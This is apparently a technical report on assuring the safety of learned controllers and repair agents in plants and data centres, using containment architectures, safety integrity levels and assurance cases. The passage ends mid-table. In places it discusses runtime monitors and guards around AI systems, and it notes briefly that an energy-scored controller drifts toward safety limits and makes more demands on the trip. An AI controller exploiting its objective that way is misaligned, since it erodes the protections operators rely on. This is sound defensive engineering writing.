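# Safety and Assurance of AI Decision Systems in Industrial and Cloud Infrastructure

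## What AI decision systems do and how engineers define failure

An AI decision system is software that chooses actions for an industrial plant, a supply chain or a computing service. It contains a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training data or trial and error rather than written rules. Such systems now adjust valves, order stock and restart failing cloud services, in some cases without a person approving each action. Safety-critical engineers, who design systems such as railway signalling and emergency shutdowns for chemical plants, have spent decades working out what counts as a failure and how much evidence a designer must provide before switching a system on. They did this for hardware and for software with a written specification, and they disagree about how much of it applies to learned components.

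### Three kinds of system

A learned controller in a plant reads sensors and sets valves, pumps or temperatures. One has for years controlled a distillation column that purifies butadiene at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber maker. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed this task. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa automated it with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to make choices that earn a higher score.

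Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes how engineers trained the controller on a simulator they built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's suggestions and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The controller then ran the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover. ENEOS says the technology has since worked in routine production for more than four years without model-related problems and has cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. Both claims come from companies with an interest in the result. Yokogawa (2025) has since announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated learned controllers run acid gas removal.

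A planning system for stock or production works over a longer timescale. It forecasts demand and decides how much to buy or make, and a bad order may cause damage weeks later. *Deep Inventory Management*, by Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues at Amazon (2022), describes a purchasing policy trained on a simulator made from historical data, and reports results from both simulation and real deployments.

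An agent that repairs a cloud service is an AI decision system built on a language model, which plans several steps and uses tools to carry them out. When an alarm goes off, the agent reads logs, settles on a probable cause and runs commands, for instance to restart a server or undo a recent software change. Microsoft offers one, Azure SRE Agent, for its own cloud. (Reinforcement-learning researchers also call a plant controller an agent, which is an older and wider use of the word.) Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that the repeated cycle of observing, reasoning and acting adds risk because errors can accumulate from one round to the next and some actions are irreversible.

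### A data hall as a running example

This example uses invented numbers. A learned controller sets the cooling of a data hall every five minutes. Air normally enters the servers at 23 °C, and air at 32 °C damages the equipment. The controller's worst possible command raises the air temperature by 1.5 °C a minute. Backup cooling is available but takes four minutes to stop the rise. A separate agent can move workloads, and the heat they produce, between this hall and others.

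Under the worst command, the air warms from 23 °C to 32 °C in six minutes. Engineers call this interval the process safety time, meaning the time between the start of a dangerous deviation and the harm if nothing intervenes. Backup cooling takes four of the six minutes, which leaves two to notice the problem and start the backup. The controller's next decision comes at minute five, when the air has reached 30.5 °C. A corrected command would have one minute to take effect, and backup cooling started then would come too late.

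Real installations partly resemble this one. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a learned heating and cooling controller that also works on a five-minute cycle, inside a fixed safety envelope. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two live trials in which the learned component had less freedom and only adjusted the targets of a trusted conventional controller. Energy savings were 13% in a mixed-use commercial building and 9% at a university campus. The same survey does not count Google's well-known data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because that would require a public primary source showing that a learned controller, rather than a form of predictive control, controls the cooling.

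### Faults, errors and failures

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Its engineers use "fault", "error" and "failure", which are interchangeable in ordinary speech, to name successive stages of a breakdown. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the usual definitions. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to do its job. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure occurs when the unit stops performing the required function or operates other than as required. In the data hall, a temperature sensor with a corroded contact has a fault. Its reading of 20 °C when the air is at 23 °C is an error. If the controller then cuts the cooling and the hall leaves its permitted range, the cooling has failed.

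The definition of failure depends on the word "required", so nobody can count failures until someone has written down the requirement. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff at the Yokkaichi plant put the reliability of their controller at 100%. They say it keeps the column within 5% of the target level, and that they would like to tighten this to about 2%. Under the tighter limit, a 3% deviation that now counts as normal operation would be a failure, even if the controller had not changed.

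In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) accept a claim of reliability only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The operating envelope is the set of stated conditions under which the claim should hold. For a cooling controller, it might cover outdoor temperature, heat load and the number of working pumps. For an agent, it would also have to cover the tools and permissions the agent can use.

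Reliability and safety are different properties. Al-Refai and colleagues describe reliability as consistent behaviour within the intended operating conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. If the designers of the data hall mistakenly require the air to stay below 35 °C, a controller that holds it at 34 °C for ten years is reliable, because it always meets the requirement, but it ruins the servers. A controller that crashes three times a week is unreliable, but it is safe with respect to overheating if it hands over to backup cooling within two minutes each time.

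Some failures are random and others systematic. A pump bearing wears out unpredictably, but the failure rate across thousands of similar pumps is fairly stable, and a second pump gives real protection. A systematic failure comes from design, specification or training, and recurs whenever its trigger does. If the cooling controller was trained only on outdoor temperatures up to 35 °C, and it responds to 38 °C by closing a valve that it should open, it will do so on every such day, and so would a second copy of the same controller.

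### Safety functions and safety integrity levels

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some plausible conditions, such as a data hall full of busy servers with its cooling throttled. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Engineers install a safety function to reach or keep a safe state when a particular hazard arises. The University of Edinburgh's *ISO 61508 Development* (2024), a set of lecture slides, describes a typical safety function as one that is needed infrequently and should then move the system into its safe state. In the data hall, the safety function starts the backup cooling at a set temperature, and the safe state is a cool hall, though keeping it cool uses a lot of electricity. Other systems, such as a stock planner, have no obvious safe state, because stopping orders is also a decision and will leave the shelves empty.

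IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. Each level limits how often a function may fail dangerously. The limit is an average probability of failing when called on for functions the plant rarely needs, and a number of dangerous failures per hour for functions that work often or continuously. The instrument maker PR electronics sets the boundary between these two groups at one demand a year. The per-demand figures and risk reduction factors below follow *SIL Calculations* (2024) by The 61508 Association, an industry group devoted to the standard, and the hourly figures follow the glossary of the software company itemis.

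| Level | Probability of failure per demand (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | > 10 to ≤ 100 | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | > 100 to ≤ 1,000 | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | > 1,000 to ≤ 10,000 | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | > 10,000 to ≤ 100,000 | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ |

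The per-hour and per-demand scales measure different quantities, so their figures can't be compared directly. A rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour is the upper edge of SIL 1 and corresponds to one failure in about 11 years of continuous operation, while a probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand is the lower edge of SIL 4.

A worked case from the 61508 Association shows how engineers calculate such a number. The safety function protects a pipeline against overpressure with three pressure transmitters, a logic unit and two shut-off valves, either of which can close the line. If hidden dangerous failures occur in one valve at a rate of λ per hour and staff test it every T hours, a failure goes undetected for half the interval on average, so the probability that the valve will not work when needed is roughly λT/2. With λ at 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ and a yearly test (8,760 hours), that gives about 0.009. Using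 two valves reduces the probability to about 0.001, and the figure for the complete function is 0.00129, a risk reduction factor of 777 and within the SIL 2 band. With the same hardware, the factor falls to 717 under a more cautious assumption about how often the redundant input channels fail from a shared cause. It falls to 295 once the calculation allows for yearly tests that miss some hidden faults.

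The logic unit contributes less than 0.2% of the total. A learned component would sit in this unit, but running a neural network on the same processors would not change the result, because the formulas cover hardware failures such as broken circuits and stuck valves and have no term for a wrong decision by a working computer. According to the itemis glossary, the bands apply to random hardware failures, and systematic faults in specification or software cannot readily be assigned a meaningful probability. For systematic faults, the standard sets requirements on the development process at each level. A buyer therefore learns little from a SIL quoted for a product with a learned component unless the vendor also says how the developers dealt with systematic failure.

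### Where the learned component sits

Much depends on whether the learned component is part of the protection. Egawa and Mariani, presenting a draft of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, distinguish three arrangements.

In the first arrangement, AI works inside the safety function. For example, a camera system may stop a robot arm when its neural network detects a person, and failing to detect someone is a dangerous failure of the protection. In the second, AI controls the equipment and a conventional safety function guards it. In the third, AI helps design or develop a safety function. For example, a language model may draft a plant's shutdown logic, and engineers then install the finished code. No learned component runs in the plant, but a mistake in the draft can remain in the installed code as a systematic fault.

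The data hall and Yokkaichi both have guarded controllers. At Yokkaichi, the controller works within rule-based limits, and the plant's earlier alarms and interlocks stay active. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa also connected its controllers at Fadhili to the existing control system to use that system's safety functions.

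The quality of the controller still matters when a guard is in place. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British professional body for engineers, warns that an AI system may increase the number of demands on the safety function behind it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the backup cooling fails on one demand in a thousand. If the old controller needed the backup once in ten years, the hall would overheat once in 10,000 years on average. If a learned controller needs it once a year, the hall would overheat once in 1,000 years on average, even though the backup is unchanged. If demands are more frequent than once a year, the per-demand column of the table no longer applies.

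### Why learned components strain these definitions

Engineers ordinarily develop safe software by moving from requirements to design to code, checking each step against the one before. According to the IET, machine learning tends to replace this process with application data and statistical inference, so the resulting algorithm inherits the imperfections of both. The designers of a cooling controller can specify a maximum air temperature but not the right valve position for every combination of weather, load and worn equipment, which is why they train the controller. At Yokkaichi, operators rang a colleague several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. It turned out to be working well. Without a written statement of correct behaviour, an operator has difficulty telling an unfamiliar good action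 from an early failure. As a partial remedy, the ENEOS engineers gave more training to models whose behaviour they found hard to explain.

Retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere in the operating envelope. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence of reliability is valid only while the conditions behind it remain materially unchanged, and that any change of model, prompt, tool or workflow calls for new tests of the affected parts. Yokogawa installed a new version of the Yokkaichi model in April 2022, after the 35-day run, so on a strict reading those 840 hours are evidence about the previous version. The controller in *From Data to Valves* learns every night from the building's own data, so the same reading would leave one day to collect evidence about each version, which is far too little to assess rare failures. Engineers must either restrict what an update can change or find an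 argument that covers the updating procedure as well as the individual model.

A decision system can also fail on inputs unlike its training data. Designers of conventional software can overlook a situation too, but they can read the rules and work out what the software will do. A neural network returns an answer for any input, and nothing in the form of the answer shows whether the training data contained anything similar. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, notes that the performance of learned cooling control has degraded in the field as conditions shifted, and that simplified assumptions about occupancy or load make simulated results look better than they should. The record at Yokkaichi is encouraging because it covers seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C and daily changes in feedstock, but it is weaker evidence about conditions outside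 that range. Such a condition could arise in the data hall without any unusual weather if the agent moved a large computing job there on a warm afternoon and gave the cooling controller a heat load that appears nowhere in its training data.

### Five views of what would make such systems safe enough

Engineers who favour containment leave the learned component unproven and surround it with a simpler, conventional safety system that can take over. Others build an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system, including the learned component, is acceptable for a stated use. Specialists in reliability statistics measure how often the system fails, in tests and in service, and state how much confidence the data support. System-safety engineers examine the whole control structure, including people and organisations, because accidents can happen even when every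 component meets its specification. Engineers who run cloud services mostly assume failures will happen and focus on keeping each one small and reversible.

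## Containment: a conventional safety system around the AI

Engineers can specify a maximum air temperature for a data hall, even though they can't specify every correct valve position. Containment uses a simple system to enforce such a limit whatever the learned component does, so engineers need to verify only the simple system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as a filter between an unverified controller and the equipment. The filter passes each command through unchanged unless the command threatens safety.

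Verifying a fixed guard does not get harder as the controller grows more complex. Engineers also need not repeat the verification when the controller changes, provided the plant stays the same. This would help with a controller that learns every night, such as the one in *From Data to Valves*.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed the standard form of containment, the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008) describes its aim as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. The architecture grew out of work on industrial computers that Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) reported in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*.

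Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with a sorting task. A programmer has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a fast one that is too complicated to prove. A small verified checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in a single pass whether the list is in order. If the fast program misses its deadline or returns a list in the wrong order, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final list is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

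Control is harder than sorting because a checker often can't determine whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would leave the plant in. In a Simplex design, the advanced controller (here the learned one) reads the sensors and proposes a command. A decision module then checks whether a trusted fallback controller could still keep the plant safe after that command. If so, the module sends the command to the equipment. Otherwise, it discards the command and gives control to the fallback, which may waste energy but keeps the plant within its limits. The learned controller regains control once a release condition is met.

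Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, the simple component runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault that the designers have assumed. In the data hall, the first property means that the agent that moves workloads must have no permission to change the settings of the backup cooling. The third property covers only the assumed faults. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults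 in the complex controller. If both controllers run on one computer and its operating system crashes, the hall loses both.

### Switching while the fallback can still recover

The design is sound only if the switch happens while the fallback can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has broken no rule because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains all states that break no rule now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. For a car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and maximum braking a, the safe set is v² ≤ 2ad. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car can travel at up to 40 metres per second when it is 100 metres from the wall, but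 only 20 when it is 25 metres away.

In the data hall, 32 °C damages the servers, the worst command warms the air by 1.5 °C a minute, and backup cooling takes four minutes to stop the rise. At that rate, the air could warm by 6 °C in those four minutes, so the backup must start by the time the air reaches 26 °C. This limit is safe only if the decision module monitors the temperature continuously. If it checks once a minute, the air could be just under the switching point at one check and 1.5 °C warmer at the next. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the common remedy of shrinking the recoverable region by the maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks, which here lowers the switching point to 24.5 °C.

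The general formula is 32 − r(b + c), where r is the worst-case warming rate, b is the time the backup needs, and c is the time between checks.

| Case | r (°C per minute) | b (minutes) | c (minutes) | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 26 °C |
| One check a minute | 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 24.5 °C |
| One check per controller decision | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 18.5 °C |
| Faster backup cooling | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 27.5 °C |
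| Heavier computing load | 2.0 | 4 | 1 | 22 °C |

Air normally enters the servers at 23 °C, so switching to the backup at 24.5 °C leaves the learned controller a margin of 1.5 °C. The controller cannot let the air reach 26 °C on a mild night, even if that would save electricity. If the temperature were checked only when the controller makes a decision, every five minutes, the switching point would fall below the normal temperature and the backup would run all the time. Faster backup equipment increases the margin more than continuous monitoring does.

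Designers can recover some of the lost operating range if they know more about the plant. The 24.5 °C rule allows for the worst command at every moment. The controller could work above 24.5 °C if the decision module could predict the effect of each proposed command. At 25 °C, a command that warms the hall by 0.5 °C a minute would bring it to 25.5 °C by the next check. The backup can recover from that temperature, so the module would accept the command. It would reject the worst command, which would bring the hall to 26.5 °C.

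Designers can also replace the fixed boundary with a simulation. Before accepting a command, the module uses the current heat load and weather to simulate what would happen if the backup took over immediately afterwards. On a cool night with half the servers idle, the worst warming rate might be 0.6 °C a minute, and the rule would then give 29 °C. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these forecasts depend on an accurate model and that noise affects them more as the simulated recovery gets longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats a safe switching rule as limited by how well the recoverable region is known.

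Simulation also removes the need to prove the fallback correct in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops this requirement for cyber-physical systems (CPS), in which computers control physical equipment. In the design Hobbs and colleagues describe, the system always stores one recovery plan that has passed a check and ends in a state known to be safe. A new plan replaces it only after passing the same check. If the fallback produces no acceptable plan in time, the system carries out the stored one. Engineers must then justify the checker, the plant model and the final safe state instead of the fallback.

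A switch can also chatter, passing control rapidly back and forth. The learned controller warms the hall to 24.5 °C, the backup cools it to 24.4 °C, the learned controller warms it again, and the repeated switching wears out the equipment. Designers can keep the backup on until the air has stayed at 23 °C for, say, ten minutes, but the hall then gets less benefit from the learned controller.

### Shields and barrier functions

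A switch replaces the controller completely. Shields and control barrier functions leave it in charge and block or adjust individual commands.

A shield suits a system with a finite list of states and actions. Before operation, designers mark the forbidden states, then work backwards to mark every state from which bad luck could force the system into a forbidden one, whatever the controller did. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. Suppose the hall has three pumps, needs two, and may lose one to a breakdown. The shield would stop the controller from taking a healthy pump out of service, because a breakdown would then leave only one running. To build the shield, designers need to list the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities, and the shield doesn't protect against outcomes they leave out. According to Hobbs and colleagues,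 reinforcement-learning researchers often use "shield" to mean a filter that operates during training, while the learner is still trying things out.

A control barrier function suits quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature. Designers choose a function h(x) of the plant's state x that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. They also need a model of the plant, usually in the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes with no command and g describes the effect of a command u. The filter accepts a command only if

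∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

where ∇h(x) is the gradient of h and α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which h changes, so the inequality limits how fast the plant may approach the edge. The limit tightens as h shrinks, and at the edge, where h is zero, the plant may not move outwards at all. If the learned controller proposes a command that breaks the inequality, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

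For the data hall, let h = 26 − T, where T is the air temperature in °C, and let α be 0.5 per minute. The inequality then limits warming to 0.5 × (26 − T) °C a minute. At 23 °C this permits even the worst command, at 25 °C it permits warming of up to 0.5 °C a minute, and at 26 °C it permits no warming. If the filter fails, the backup can still recover from 26 °C, provided something else detects the failure at once.

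The example assumes that a cooling command takes effect immediately. If cold water takes several minutes to arrive, the filter could issue a command to stop the warming at 26 °C, but the temperature could still rise to 30 °C. The function h must then depend on the warming rate as well as the temperature, just as the car's safe set includes speed. Designers also have to show that, at every point in the safe set, at least one available command satisfies the inequality. Otherwise, the system could reach a state where the filter has no command that keeps it safe.

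Researchers disagree about whether chatter is a weakness of safety filters or of switching. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with switching and say that barrier-based filters make smooth corrections but need more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chattering as a weakness of safety filters and recommends Simplex for real-time systems with limited computing resources.

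### How reliable the protection must be

A correct switching point is useless if the backup fails to start. Process engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to work out how reliable each safeguard must be. They multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each independent safeguard fails, then compare the result with the frequency of damage they can tolerate.

Suppose the learned controller issues one unsafe command a year, and an operator who hears the alarm fails to correct it one time in ten. The automatic trip, which starts the backup cooling, fails with probability p when needed. The owner will tolerate damage once in a thousand years. Then

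1 × 0.1 × p ≤ 0.001, so p ≤ 0.01.

The trip must fail no more than once in a hundred demands, which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The 61508 Association's pipeline protection would comfortably meet that limit, even on its most cautious assumptions. But the limit gives credit for the operator stepping in, which is optimistic because the worst command takes the air from 23 °C to the trip point in one minute. Without that credit, the trip must fail no more than once in a thousand demands.

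The calculation also assumes that the trip is rarely needed. In this example it is needed once in ten years, because the operator catches nine unsafe commands out of ten. A learned controller may need it much more often. If warmer air saves electricity, the permitted temperature that uses the least electricity is right at the limit, and a controller scored on energy use will tend to work close to it. If it crosses the limit once a week and the operator still catches nine in ten, about five demands a year reach the trip. At more than one demand a year, the trip is in high-demand operation, and the calculation no longer applies.

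For example, if a trip just meets the target of 0.01 with a yearly test, the λT/2 formula gives a dangerous failure rate of 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years. With one demand a decade, the yearly test will usually find a failed trip before the next demand, but with a demand every ten weeks, the demand usually comes first and the servers overheat. Damage then occurs about once in 60 years, slightly less often than the trip fails, because the test still finds some of the faults. Multiplying 5.2 demands a year by 0.01 gives once in 19 years, which is also wrong, because it treats each demand as an independent chance of failure, when a single hidden fault disables the trip until someone repairs it.

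In high-demand operation, the engineer has to limit the trip's rate of dangerous failure directly. The target of once in a thousand years is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is near the demanding end of SIL 2 on the hourly scale. This is about 20 times lower than the rate of the trip in the example. It may be cheaper to add an ordinary limiter at 24 °C, so that the controller seldom triggers the trip.

This weakens the claim that the learned component does not need to be trusted. A proof that the switch happens in time holds for any controller, but an estimate of how often damage will occur depends on how often the safety system has to take over from this particular controller, and retraining can change that suddenly. Hobbs and colleagues themselves say that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller. An engineer who relies on containment should therefore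 count demands on the trip after every update and treat a rise as a warning, even if the trip worked every time.

### Learned controllers in service

In an early large-scale example, a learned system began recommending cooling settings for Google's data centres in 2016, and operators decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of around 40% of cooling energy. Operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out, and in 2018 Google let the system act directly.

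*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the safeguards around an AI that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predict how possible actions will affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the best remaining one against a list of safety constraints written by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checks that action against its own constraints. If the AI violates a constraint, the system moves smoothly to a neutral state, with conventional rules as the backup. Operators can take over at any time.

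Google also confined the controller to a narrower operating range than it might have, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings. Even so, the improvement over past performance rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. It is unclear from the accounts whether the 40% and 12% figures share a baseline, so the difference between them can't be used to measure the savings lost to caution.

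*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the two building trials that saved 9% and 13%, which used an algorithm similar to Google's. The team came from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. In each three-month trial, the learned controller and Trane's conventional one ran the cooling plant on alternate days. The team ignored the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and load.

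The controller worked under 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. Every five minutes it generated about 100,000 candidate commands that met all 59 command constraints. It then removed those that its neural networks predicted would break any of the other 24, adding a margin for the networks' uncertainty. The command constraints were therefore guaranteed, but the limits on temperatures and flows held only if the predictions were right. The team accepted this because small violations were permissible, and the controller met these limits about as often as the conventional one. This kind of filter improves the controller's behaviour, but it isn't independent protection, because it relies on the same networks the controller uses to choose commands. Independent protection came from the building management system, which ran its own safety checks on commands and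 could alter them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the controller also handed control back to the conventional rules when it could find no safe action.

At Yokkaichi, conventional interlocks stayed active around the controller. Yokogawa (2022) reports that before the 35-day run, engineers also tested the model on past operating data, including periods when the plant had problems, and planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller after it had run in the field for almost a year, according to Yokogawa (2023).

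These deployments are good evidence that conventional protection can surround a learned controller without eliminating the savings, but weaker evidence about rare accidents. Neither Gamble and Gao nor Yokogawa reports how often the protection had to act, the figure needed for a layer-of-protection analysis.

### Envelopes that are wrong or incomplete

The guard enforces only the limits that somebody has written down. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule, but had great difficulty listing every rule in advance and in mathematical form. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some measured and others adjustable by the manager. Some combinations of constraints left the controller with no permissible action, and others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. The team had to work through the rules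 with Trane and the managers to find out which ones the buildings needed.

An envelope can also become wrong after engineers have checked it. Suppose the agent moves a large computing job into the hall and raises the worst warming rate from 1.5 to 2 °C a minute. As the table shows, the switching point should then be 22 °C, which is below the normal operating temperature. With the trip still at 24.5 °C, the air could reach 34.5 °C. Neither the cooling controller nor the trip has malfunctioned, but another system has invalidated the heat-load assumption used to set the trip.

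Supporters of containment have two replies. One is to make the assumption part of the envelope by capping the heat load, so that the agent can't move a job into the hall that the trip wasn't designed for. The other is to design for uncertainty. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how far the plant has departed from its model and can trigger the switch before the plant reaches the boundary. Its fallback tolerates a class of physical failures as well as software faults. Neither remedy covers a hazard nobody thought of. Conventional controllers have this problem too, but a learned controller makes it worse because it searches for profitable settings that no operator has tried, and the rules may not cover some of them.

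### Plants without a safe state

Containment works best when the fallback can bring the plant to a safe state and keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a safe state may be a repeating pattern, such as flying in a safe circle, since an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. The fallback may need to do only one thing. In 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona, and the aircraft dropped more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system saved him by rolling the wings level and pulling the nose up. The unverified controller was a person, but the system would have worked the same way for a neural network.

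A needless pull-up can be dangerous, for instance during landing or aerial refuelling, so the designers of the F-16 system ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". Pilots could switch the system off, and one said that a single false activation would probably make pilots do so. The designers therefore had the system wait until an alert pilot would already have acted, which left less than 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. A data hall's safety system can intervene earlier, because starting the backup needlessly mostly wastes electricity.

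*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for agents. A gateway checks each proposed action and simulates it where possible, and the agent can use only tools with narrow permissions. If a check fails, a supervisor stops all action, explains why and calls a person. The paper's example is an agent that looks after the batteries of autonomous vehicles, and Nowaczyk suggests the design would suit data centres with minor changes.

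Stopping is a good fallback when the agent has not yet acted and the service can wait, but a poor one if the agent has shut down the old copy of a database and not yet started the new one. The agent's actions are also harder to check, because engineers can write an equation for how air warms but have nothing comparable for how restarting a server affects the services that depend on it. Al-Refai and colleagues find the same gap in agents for power grids, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks, where few guarantees hold when conditions change and designers have made little use of formal verification and runtime monitoring. Limits on tools and permissions still reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't provide the kind of guarantee that a recoverable set provides for a cooling plant.

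### Shared sensors

Layer-of-protection analysis multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. A shared temperature sensor breaks that condition, because one fault can cause a dangerous command and also keep the alarm and the trip from responding in time. Suppose the controller, the operator's alarm and the trip all use the corroded sensor from the earlier example, which reads 3 °C too low. The controller cuts the cooling, the alarm stays silent, and the trip set at 24.5 °C does nothing until the air actually reaches 27.5 °C. The backup then needs four minutes, and the air passes 33 °C.

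A fault in the shared sensor limits what the other safeguards can achieve, even if it never causes the unsafe command. If the sensor gives a misleading reading on one occasion in a hundred, then however reliable the rest of the trip is, one unsafe command a year leads to damage at least once in a hundred years on average, which is ten times the tolerable frequency.

Luo and colleagues saw temperature sensors drift over time and then jump when someone recalibrated them. Their learned controller partly corrected for these errors by itself, which helped save energy. But a safety trip with a fixed threshold on the same sensor does not correct for them, so the controller's good performance could hide a sensor fault that has already weakened the protection.

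The usual remedies are conventional. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component is still sending signals and that its readings are plausible, though a reading of 20 °C in a cool hall would pass both checks. Stronger protection comes from a separate sensor for the trip, preferably of a different type and on a different calibration schedule. If the trip acts on the higher of the two sensor readings, a sensor that reads low can't delay it, and one that reads high only starts the backup cooling too soon.

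## Assurance cases: arguing that the learned component is safe enough

A simple trip can protect a data hall from overheating because a thermometer is enough to detect the problem, but some other safety tasks have no simple substitute. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI that monitors the danger zone around a circular saw. Nobody can write a short rule for recognising a hand near the blade, so engineers would train a neural network to do it. If the network is the only protection, the saw will keep running when the network misses a hand.

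Researchers at the University of York hold that a learned component needs an explicit safety argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) states that established software assurance methods do not apply to such a component, because its developers replace the detailed specification with data sets. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) permits engineers to set less demanding requirements for the learned component if a conventional component or a person can also prevent the harm, though they must account for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

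A learned component contained by a safety trip also needs a safety argument, because the rate of damage in the data hall depends on how often the controller's actions require the trip to act.

### Claims, strategies and evidence

Engineers call an assurance case a safety case when its main claim is about safety. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which arranges the argument as a tree. A goal is a claim, such as "the trip starts the backup cooling in time". A strategy explains how the author divides a goal into smaller goals. Context states the conditions under which a goal should hold, and assumptions and justifications have their own symbols. Solutions are at the bottom of the tree and point to evidence such as a test report. A mark on a goal shows that it still has no support.

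The tree lets a reviewer challenge one link at a time. Suppose the goal about the trip is supported by a test report for each valve. The reviewer can question the evidence by asking whether the reports describe the valves now in the plant. The reviewer can also question the reasoning by asking whether working valves are enough for the trip to start in time, which better test reports would not show.

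### The six stages of AMLAS

York's method, AMLAS, builds such a tree for a learned component during the component's development. Each stage of AMLAS comes with a pattern, a reusable piece of argument with blanks for the details of the system.

| Stage | What it produces | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, with descriptions of the system and its environment | The component meets its safety requirements in the stated environment |
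| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they are the right ones | The model's requirements capture the intent of the component's requirements |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and checks on all three | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The developers chose and trained the model appropriately |
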